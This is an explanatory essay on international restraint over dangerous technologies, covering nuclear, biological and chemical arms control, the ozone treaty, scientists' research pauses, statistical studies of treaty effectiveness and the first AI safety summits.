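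The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the summit a missed opportunity. The same three countries had made a stronger statement with Britain and France in 2022. The five have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. In December 2026 there were still no negotiations on cutting or limiting arsenals.

The European Council on Foreign Relations is more hopeful about small steps. It suggests that all three countries warn each other before missile launches, as Russia already does with each of the other two, and that China open its own risk reduction centre. The three might later agree to New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China would be unlikely to exceed even if it filled all its silos. Launch warnings look the most promising because nobody gains by breaking the agreement, which is also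 why the hotline worked. A limit on missiles without inspections would be much less reliable.

### Why no one has used a nuclear weapon since 1945

Many strategists credit deterrence with preventing a major war between the two superpowers, because a leader who attacks a nuclear power must expect a nuclear reply. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and both governments then took care to avoid escalation. One can read this as proof that deterrence works, or as a warning that it doesn't keep nuclear powers from bombing each other.

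Deterrence is a weaker explanation for restraint in wars against countries without nuclear weapons. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using its nuclear weapons, though it had much less reason to fear retaliation. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that American leaders came to see these weapons as morally unusable. Leaders also had practical reasons to hold back, such as a shortage of suitable targets and the reaction of allies. The taboo may be weaker among the public. In a survey experiment published by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in 2017, close to 60% of American respondents approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to save 20,000 American soldiers in an imagined war.

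Fear and conscience do not protect against false alarms, and there have been several. In 1979 a training program caused screens at the American air defence headquarters to show a massive Soviet attack, and officers took several minutes to establish that it was false. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small signalling charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

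It is easy to overstate how close these incidents came to war. The submarine's crewmen gave conflicting accounts, and Petrov's superiors would have had other information before deciding to launch anything. Someone also caught the mistake in each alarm, as the system was supposed to ensure. But in 1983 that depended heavily on Petrov's judgement, and another officer might have passed the warning on.

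The absence of nuclear use since 1945 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1% a year, the world would still have had about a 44% chance of getting through those 81 years without it. At 2% a year the chance would be about 19%, and at 5% less than 2%. So the record is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but it is little help in distinguishing 1% from something much lower.

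Treaties can't be the main reason nuclear war has been avoided. They hardly existed in the most dangerous years, before 1963, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that bans the weapons outright. They may still have made war less likely by limiting the number of nuclear powers and giving each side a clearer view of the other's forces. Some agreements also address false alarms, but a warning has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before it became clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

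## Biological weapons, the ozone layer and restraint by scientists

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) goes further than any nuclear treaty the great powers have joined. Almost every country is now a member and has promised never to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins as weapons. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of its three sponsors, was violating it from the day it took effect in 1975.

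### A total ban that nobody checks

President Richard Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Germs act slowly and can spread back to the attacker, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. Biological weapons were a cheap means of mass killing that would mainly have helped weaker countries, so the United States lost little by giving them up. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its soil, and Britain and the United States settled for a treaty without them.

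Compliance would have been hard to check anyway. The convention allows work on any germ for peaceful purposes, and the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, accusing the United States of supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China voted with Russia for an inquiry.

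Soviet leaders expanded their own programme just as the ban came into force. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian maker of medicines. At its height the whole programme employed about 60,000 people. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war, and bred antibiotic-resistant strains.

In April 1979 a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and two years later a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. It had taken more than a decade to establish the cause, even though dozens of people had died. Outsiders learned the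 scale of the Soviet programme mainly from defectors, above all Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, in 1992.

Alibek wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991 and found them abandoned or converted. If his superiors also thought the Americans were cheating, the two countries were in something like an assurance game, and inspections might have removed one reason for the Soviet programme. But the leadership may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did.

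### The failed protocol and the current talks

From 1995 the members negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that inspectors still could not have told a weapons programme from legitimate work, and that their visits would have exposed commercial secrets and American defences against biological weapons. The first point is fair, since a state that cheated would be unlikely to declare a secret weapons laboratory. Supporters replied that such a state would at least have had to give outside inspectors a consistent false account for years.

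In the autumn of 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory. If so, even his colleagues had failed to notice what he was doing, and a visiting inspector would have had little chance of detecting it.

In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to review compliance, verification and scientific advice. The group works by consensus, so a single member can block any decision. In December 2024 it narrowly failed to create two modest bodies, one for scientific advice and one for technical help. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he gave few details.

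The group had hoped to finish by the end of 2025, but a year later experts were still discussing fairly basic questions. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes meetings on how members might get scientific advice. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that any new measures must also cover AI-related threats and attacks on farming and equipment.

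The UN secretary-general can send experts to investigate an alleged biological or chemical attack, which partly makes up for the lack of inspectors. In October 2026, Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states asked for a review of the 1990 rules for these investigations, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Rules that old probably need updating, but a review could also make investigations easier to block.

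### Chemical weapons, with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is also a total ban, but it created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors monitored their destruction until the United States eliminated the last of its declared stocks in July 2023. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. A member can demand a short-notice search of any site in another member state, though none has done so.

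A ban on chemical weapons is easier to verify than a ban on biological ones, because a useful chemical arsenal weighs many tonnes and requires particular ingredients, whereas someone can regrow a germ from a single vial. The American chemical industry also helped design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention and supported the treaty, while drug companies lobbied against intrusive visits under the BWC protocol.

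Syria joined the convention in 2013, after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries shipped out and destroyed, but the declaration was incomplete. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and joint UN and OPCW investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Russia then vetoed renewing their mandate. In 2021 the other members imposed a mild penalty, suspending Syria's voting rights.

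The inspectors could identify the culprit, but other governments would not or could not punish it, much as with North Korea's bomb. The treaty still did some good, since the Syrian government fought the rest of its civil war without most of its chemical arsenal.

### How the ozone treaty made joining worthwhile

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments required every country to stop using them.

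The Montreal Protocol hardly posed a dilemma for the United States. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about 21 billion dollars and bring it benefits of some 3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer up to 2165. Acting alone would still have brought benefits of about 1.4 trillion. Any estimate that runs to 2165 is open to dispute, but the United States would have gained by acting alone even if the benefits had been one-fiftieth as large.

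Poorer countries had more reason to stay out of the Montreal Protocol. They wanted cheap refrigerators, had done little to damage the ozone layer, and would benefit from its repair whether or not they joined. The treaty's trade rules and its help for poorer countries changed their choice. Members stopped trading CFCs with non-members and stopped buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Poorer countries also got about ten more years to switch, and from 1990 a fund paid for by rich countries covered the extra cost.

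A hypothetical example shows how the provisions worked together. Suppose that switching costs a country 5 and brings it a benefit of 1, and that a non-member loses 0.1 in trade for every country in the treaty. Joining has a net cost of 4, so a country stays out while there are fewer than 40 members and joins once there are more, because its trade loss would then exceed 4. The trade rule turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game with a tipping point. If the fund pays 3 of the cost, the tipping point falls to 10 members, and cheaper substitutes lower it further.

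The order in which countries joined fits this account. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the rich countries had agreed to pay, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol. No large treaty has come much closer to being self-enforcing. Members could also credibly threaten to apply the trade rule, because the products were a small part of world trade and their own manufacturers welcomed the removal of cheap competition.

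Substitutes mattered at least as much. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, began to support international limits in 1986 and expected to sell the replacements. Companies had little reason to develop substitutes before then. The prospect of regulation helped prompt them to do so, and the substitutes made regulation cheap.

Countries have since phased out about 99% of the substances the protocol controls. A UN-backed panel reported in 2023 that the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

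### A test of detection

All production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, should have ended by 2010. Stations around the world measure the gas in the air, and in 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that its decline had slowed sharply. The simplest explanation was that someone had begun to emit about 13,000 more tonnes a year after 2012. Investigators from an environmental group found foam factories in China using the gas, and some of the factories admitted it openly. In 2019 scientists used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase, perhaps more, to eastern China.

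China's government raided factories, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. The protocol worked, but slowly, as the extra emissions went on for about six years before they were exposed. Nobody has located the source of the rest of these emissions, because few stations cover the other likely regions. The delay did little harm because the ozone layer takes decades to heal anyway, but a six-year delay in noticing a secret germ weapons programme could do far more harm.

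### Scientists who stop themselves

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different species. They feared that an altered bacterium might spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, with stricter rules for more dangerous experiments, and to put off the riskiest ones. The US National Institutes of Health made these proposals conditions of its grants in 1976.

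As far as anyone knows, scientists respected the pause. It was short, and the field was small enough for most of its leaders to fit into one hall. They left germ warfare off the meeting's agenda, and Soviet scientists attended while their government was preparing to use the same technique in weapons.

Later pauses concerned *gain-of-function* research, which gives a germ new or stronger abilities. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. Flu researchers announced a 60-day halt in January 2012 and extended it to a year. The American government stopped funding such work on flu and two related groups of coronaviruses from 2014 to 2017, then allowed funding case by case.

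The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) goes further by banning federal money for work that could seriously harm society and is likely to have one of seven results, such as helping a germ spread or weakening a vaccine against it. Researchers first classify their own projects. An independent body will review borderline proposals and may audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers report as posing no danger. A researcher who fails to report a dangerous result can lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies have 180 days from 20 July to write detailed rules, and a suspension ordered in 2025 stays in place until the new system is working.

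In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the ban and notes that it would cover experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are so broad that the country will be worse at responding to outbreaks. Both could be right, since an experiment that reveals which mutations to watch for may also create the kind of virus people fear.

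The larger gap is privately funded work, which would take a new law to stop, according to the policy's first footnote. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no overarching federal law sets enforceable penalties for unsafe laboratories. The policy also does not restrict purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on an official list of concern.

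### The call not to create mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and use right-handed sugars in their DNA. *Mirror life* would be an organism with the handedness of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and 38 scientists warned against doing so in *Science* in December 2024. They also published a 299-page technical report explaining why. Several of them had previously seen creating such an organism as a long-term goal.

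*Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by co-hosts of a conference on the subject, argues that a mirror bacterium could infect many species. The immune systems of people, animals and plants recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss it. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it, and most antibiotics would probably not work. However, a mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could digest. Irtafax reports that British government advisers have also pointed out that its reversed shape might make it less able to infect normal cells.

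Much of this is extrapolation, and some of it can't be confirmed without creating the organism. But the benefits of creating it seem tiny compared with the possible harm. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), the synthetic biologist John Glass says "pretty much everyone agrees" with the title. Agreement is much easier here than in the bird flu dispute because few scientists are being asked to give up work they are already doing.

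Institutions have responded fairly fast. In March 2026 a scientific board that advises the UN secretary-general called the risks of mirror organisms "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to work out rules. A UNESCO bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium. The American ban on funding dangerous research covers the creation of mirror organisms, and in September scientists and officials met in Singapore to discuss recommendations. But no binding global ban exists, and a single well-funded laboratory could defeat a voluntary ban by ignoring it.

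Scientists disagree about how early to stop research that could lead to mirror cells. Mirror molecules are useful because the body breaks them down slowly, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. But the methods for making larger mirror molecules would also help someone build a mirror cell. The Singapore hosts suggest increasing scrutiny step by step as research comes closer to a living organism. This seems sensible, but someone would still have to decide where research should stop.

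In 2024 the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. Researchers at the University of Minnesota have since used non-living parts to build a synthetic cell that can copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations, though it is neither mirrored nor fully alive. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that a powerful enough AI could make mirror bacteria possible much sooner.

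### Sharing germs and vaccines

Members of the World Health Organization adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. They postponed the hardest part, an annex on access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits, and countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished.

In exchange for vaccines, a country with an outbreak would send samples and genetic sequences to foreign laboratories within days, but the vaccines might arrive a year later, when the countries that make them want them too. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Reporting an outbreak promptly can also hurt a country. South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and other countries responded with travel bans.

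Poorer countries therefore want the benefits guaranteed in advance. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Richer countries with drug industries worry that strict conditions would slow research or discourage companies from taking part.

Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS). *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that they were still discussing that autumn which pathogens the annex should cover, which laboratories and sequence databases could take part, and who should advise the system. A ninth round ended on 13 November without a final text, though its Brazilian co-chair said there had been significant progress,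 according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Three more rounds are due between January and March, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

### Comparing the cases

The theory suggests that restraint is easier when it requires little sacrifice, when others can check it, when few actors have to agree and when what is banned has little military value. The table shows rough judgements of how well these conditions were met in the cases where people agreed to hold back.

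| Case | Cost of restraint | Ease of checking | Who must hold back | Military value | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weapons | Low for the United States, higher in Soviet eyes | Very hard | Every state with good laboratories | Disputed | A vast secret programme by a founding member |
| Chemical weapons | Moderate | Fairly easy for large stocks | Armed forces and the chemical industry | Limited against a prepared army | Declared stocks destroyed, but attacks in Syria |
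| CFCs | Low once substitutes existed | Easy but slow | At first, a small number of companies | Very low | About 99% phased out |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A delay of some months | Informal | A small research community | Unclear at the time | Apparently respected |
| Mirror life | Very low so far | Hard | A few advanced laboratories, more later | Uncertain | Nobody has made any |

Agreements to restrict a technology seem to suffer most when the technology has military value. Governments that wanted weapons committed the worst violations, and no higher authority could stop them. The foam factories broke the rules for profit, and China's government could close them once it decided to.

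Good inspections helped greatly to control chemical weapons but did not protect the people of Khan Shaykhun. The researchers who paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 did so with almost no checking, but the pause lasted only a few months and they gave up little.

Five cases can't show which of these features matters most. Even if each of the four features were either favourable or unfavourable, there would be sixteen possible combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. The features also tend to occur together. The ozone treaty benefited from cheap substitutes, measurable gases, few producers and almost no military opposition, as well as trade rules and a fund, so nobody can say whether it would have succeeded if any one of these had been missing. Barrett stresses the trade rules, while a historian of DuPont might stress the substitutes.

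Treaties that nobody can check can also look more successful than they are. Scientists noticed that CFC-11 was not declining as expected because they were measuring it. For more than a decade after 1975, nobody proved that any major power had violated the BWC, although thousands of people were working in Biopreparat. Violations by a similar programme today might also go unproven.

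## Statistical studies of whether treaties work

Suppose 100 countries may join a treaty against some weapon. Sixty have no interest in it and will never build it. The other 40 are tempted, and half of those will build it whether they join or not, so the treaty has no effect. An uninterested country gives up nothing by joining, so 50 of the 60 join, but only 10 of the tempted countries do.

| | Members | Non-members |
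| --- | --- | --- |
| Not tempted | 0 of 50 build it | 0 of 10 build it |
| Tempted | 5 of 10 build it | 15 of 30 build it |
| All | 5 of 60 (8%) | 15 of 40 (38%) |

Non-members build the weapon more than four times as often as members, so a researcher who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the treaty was very effective. The error comes from *selection bias*, because countries tend to join treaties they already mean to keep. The bias can also hide a treaty's success. If the countries with the worst problems are the ones that join, members may do worse than non-members even though the treaty helps them, just as hospital patients are sicker than people outside.

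### How researchers try to correct for it

*Matching* compares members with non-members that resemble them. In the table, tempted members and tempted non-members build the weapon equally often, so the false effect disappears. But researchers can match countries only on what they can observe, such as wealth or hostile neighbours, and a government that secretly wants a weapon has good reason to hide it.

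An *instrument* is something that changes whether a country joins a treaty but affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose countries whose constitutions make ratification easy join 20 percentage points more often than other countries and build the banned weapon 2 points less often. If the constitution affects weapon-building only through membership, joining must have lowered the chance of building the weapon by 10 points (2 divided by 0.2) in countries whose decision to join depended on the constitution. This assumption is hard to satisfy, since a constitution that restrains leaders from signing treaties may also restrain them from building weapons.

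Before-and-after designs compare each country that joins a treaty with its own past, and usually with what happened over the same years in countries that did not join. This removes fixed differences between countries, but not changes that happen at the same time as joining. Australia, one of the cases in *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), ratified the NPT in January 1973, weeks after voters replaced a coalition in which some leaders had wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore count the election's effects as effects of the treaty.

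Political scientists debated whether treaties work by studying Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which countries promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current business. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries which accepted the article complied with it more. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the commitment had little effect of its own once her model accounted for hidden reasons to sign. In *Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Daniel Hopkins agreed that countries do not join at random but denied that this makes treaties useless, since they still found an effect after matching similar countries. The two sides used much the same data, and their answers depended on their assumptions about motives they could not observe.

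A treaty can be useful even if it only sorts countries. In the table, 40% of all countries are tempted, but only 17% of members are. A country that would give up the weapon if its neighbour did therefore has a little more reason to trust a neighbour that joins, and an assurance game requires that kind of trust. Kaplow (2015) similarly argues that membership of several such agreements together reveals what a state wants and can change how others behave.

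### The largest review

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to combine all the quantitative research. They searched 24,096 records, found 224 studies of treaties among more than two countries, and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. They sorted the treaties into six areas: environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects.

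One likely reason is that trade deals partly enforce themselves. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions and can bring a claim against a member that breaks its commitments. When a government tortures its own citizens, other governments have no matching concession to withdraw. Trade is also easier to measure than torture, although economists argued for years about whether the World Trade Organization increases trade, after Andrew Rose found no clear effect in 2004.

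Outside trade and finance, the review found that treaties with enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, did better, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they concern trade or finance. They also report that treaties negotiated among more countries tended to achieve less, perhaps because each additional government weakens the text.

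The finding on enforcement fits Barrett's theory, but it is a correlation too. Governments that accept penalties may be the ones that already intend to comply. The opposite bias is also possible. A credible threat may deter most potential violators, so that only the most determined are punished and penalties look useless.

Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that studies measuring effects from signature found the largest ones, while those measuring from ratification found much smaller effects and those measuring from entry into force found none. He takes this as evidence that negotiating and signing change what governments regard as normal. But the same pattern would appear if treaties did nothing and governments signed them after already deciding to change course.

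### What the review can't settle

The policy summary's title overstates the evidence. Poirier and Hoffman themselves write that many treaties "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", which are very different findings. More than 250,000 treaties exist, but the pooled results come from just 82 studies. Pooling reduces random error, but if most of the studies share a selection bias, the average will have it too.

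To put child labour and trade flows on one scale, the reviewers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is normally an estimate divided by its standard error. A study with four times as much data will have roughly twice the Z-statistic for the same effect, so the pooled figures mix the size of a treaty's effect with the precision of the measurement.

Researchers also have to decide which effects a treaty was intended to have and which policy area it belongs to. The Montreal Protocol is an environmental treaty, but countries joined partly because it restricted trade with non-members. An average for environmental treaties combines it with treaties that cannot restrict trade.

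The most surprising result is Poirier and Hoffman's finding that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child is associated with more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards, though political scientists who have looked for those rewards have found very few. Every UN member except the United States has joined the convention, most of them within about five years, which leaves almost no non-members to compare them with. The association is therefore weak evidence that the convention hurt children.

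For existential risk, the review's most important limit is its scope. It left out treaties between two countries, which excluded SALT I, the INF Treaty, both START agreements and the hotline. It also began as a study of health. Its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed environment, finance, health, human rights, humanitarianism and trade as examples of the areas to compare, and did not mention security. The review gives good reason to doubt that a promise with no penalties will change much, but it provides little evidence about arms control between two rivals.

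### Has the NPT slowed the spread of nuclear weapons?

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 quantitative studies of the treaty. Six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

The most careful study is Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), which examines the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Using data on each country in each year, they estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then matched members with non-members that were similar on that estimate and other variables. The yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, an almost sixfold difference. Members were also significantly less likely to acquire them.

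CSIS acknowledges that Fuhrmann and Lupu's tests suggest a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the result. But a secret wish for the bomb is the obvious candidate, and it may well be that large. CSIS describes several kinds of member that look identical in the data. Some never wanted a bomb. Others did, but joined under pressure from allies and then found that inspections made a secret programme too risky. In others, a new government regretted its predecessor's signature but feared the alarm that leaving would cause. The treaty restrained only the last two groups, and no country will announce which it belongs to. CSIS concludes that it may be impossible to determine the treaty's effect with any statistical method.

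There are also few cases to study. Only four countries are generally thought to have built their first bomb after the treaty took effect in 1970: India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. Adding or removing one could change a study's findings about successful programmes. Studies of attempts to build a bomb have more cases, but historians disagree about when many secret programmes started and stopped.

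Comparing members with non-members may also understate the treaty's effect. If the treaty led suppliers to refuse nuclear equipment to non-members, it made bombs harder to build in those countries too, and the comparison misses any effect that both groups share. Supporters point out in CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. That record is impressive, though North Korea made much of its progress toward a weapon before it left the treaty. The treaty probably did slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but the sixfold figure is not reliable.

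### Why arms control is rare

These studies can only examine agreements that exist, and most weapons have never been under one. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a "transparency-security trade-off". An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating without giving the inspecting side a dangerous advantage, but inspectors who can see whether a base holds banned missiles can also see how to attack it. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why agreements are rare, because a state could prove that it is complying by letting its rival inspect.

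In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. In each period, a secret attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side detects it with probability τ. Let G be how much better off the first state would be armed than punished, and R the reward it receives for complying and loses if it is exposed. Leaving out a discount factor close to 1, it will comply if

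(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × R ≥ λG − k

Suppose λ is 0.1, G is 80 and k is 1, and that a deal would save the two states a combined 20 by avoiding a conflict. The right-hand side is then 7. Even if the first state received all 20 as its reward, it would comply only if τ was at least 28%. If spies and satellites detect only 15% of attempts, the two sides need inspections.

Suppose inspections raise τ to 40%. The reward has to be at least 15.2, which leaves 4.8 for the monitoring state. If its inspectors learn enough about the other side's defences to make an attack worth 5 more than before, attacking becomes better than keeping the deal. The inspected state can foresee this and will refuse to let them in, so the two states can't reach an agreement even though both would gain from one.

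Coe and Vaynman look for this trade-off in three historical cases:

- After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries that its weapons programmes had ended.
- Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits without them. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count.
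- Documents from the Cold War show the superpowers worrying about the trade-off in virtually every negotiation. Most of their agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside, and they accepted inspections only when these would reveal little else.

These three arms races are important because they account for almost 40% of all the world's arming in the past two centuries. But they were chosen rather than randomly sampled, and other explanations fit some of the same facts. Saddam Hussein, for example, also wanted Iran to think he might still have chemical and biological weapons, which gave him a reason to obstruct inspectors whatever the Americans were doing. The theory does explain well why negotiators spend so long on details such as the covers over warheads in New START inspections, which make the trade-off milder.

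Jane Vaynman's book argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). Gorbachev's acceptance of inspections seems to fit this argument. Naomi Egel and Vaynman add in War on the Rocks that rivals have reached agreements in both tense and calm periods, so bad relations alone need not rule them out.

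### Technologies with civilian uses

Later research applied the same reasoning to 24 military technologies, nearly all of which have some civilian use. It classified them by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need to see more when the two uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, they will see many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

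| | Few uses | Used almost everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: the fewest obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited access |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: intrusive but tolerable inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: hardly any agreements |

The pattern is striking, but researchers made these classifications by judgement, already knowing which technologies had produced treaties. They could easily have rated a technology as harder to recognise because negotiators had failed to control it. Advanced AI seems to belong in the bottom right corner because a bank and an army can use the same model, though the data centres used to train it may be easier to inspect than the software.

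### When one failure is too many

A treaty that is very successful on average may still be far too weak if a single violation could be fatal. Suppose ten countries could each build a technology that would end humanity, and a treaty cut each country's yearly chance of building it from 6.65% to 1.14%, the difference that Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated for pursuing nuclear weapons. If the countries acted independently, the chance that at least one built it would fall from 50% to 11% a year. By the usual standards of treaty research this would be an extraordinary success, but the chance of human extinction within ten years would still be 68%.

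A treaty may be extremely valuable even though no study could detect its effect. Suppose a treaty cut a country's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. A conventional study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 4,700 country-years with the treaty and as many without it. The catastrophe would also have to happen in some of those years, so the study would be impossible for a catastrophe that would kill everyone.

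Researchers can still test the steps such a treaty would depend on. They can measure whether governments report honestly, how often inspectors find violations planted as a test, and how quickly other members respond. If inspectors miss half the planted violations, negotiators can fix the inspections before relying on them.

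## Talks between governments on advanced AI

Between November 2023 and December 2026, governments held four large summits on AI, created two United Nations bodies for it and opened direct talks between the United States and China. No government has agreed in any of these forums to limit how powerful an AI system may become or how fast companies may build one. The agreement most likely to matter in an emergency is a plan for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents, but as of November 2026 they had not settled most of its details.

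### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They promised to study the danger together, and to some extent they did. Britain and the United States set up public institutes to test advanced models, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led an international scientific report on AI safety.

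The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced slightly stronger written commitments. Twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. China did not sign. The next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", while the British government said the statement did not sufficiently address national security. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce 109 billion euros of investment in French AI.

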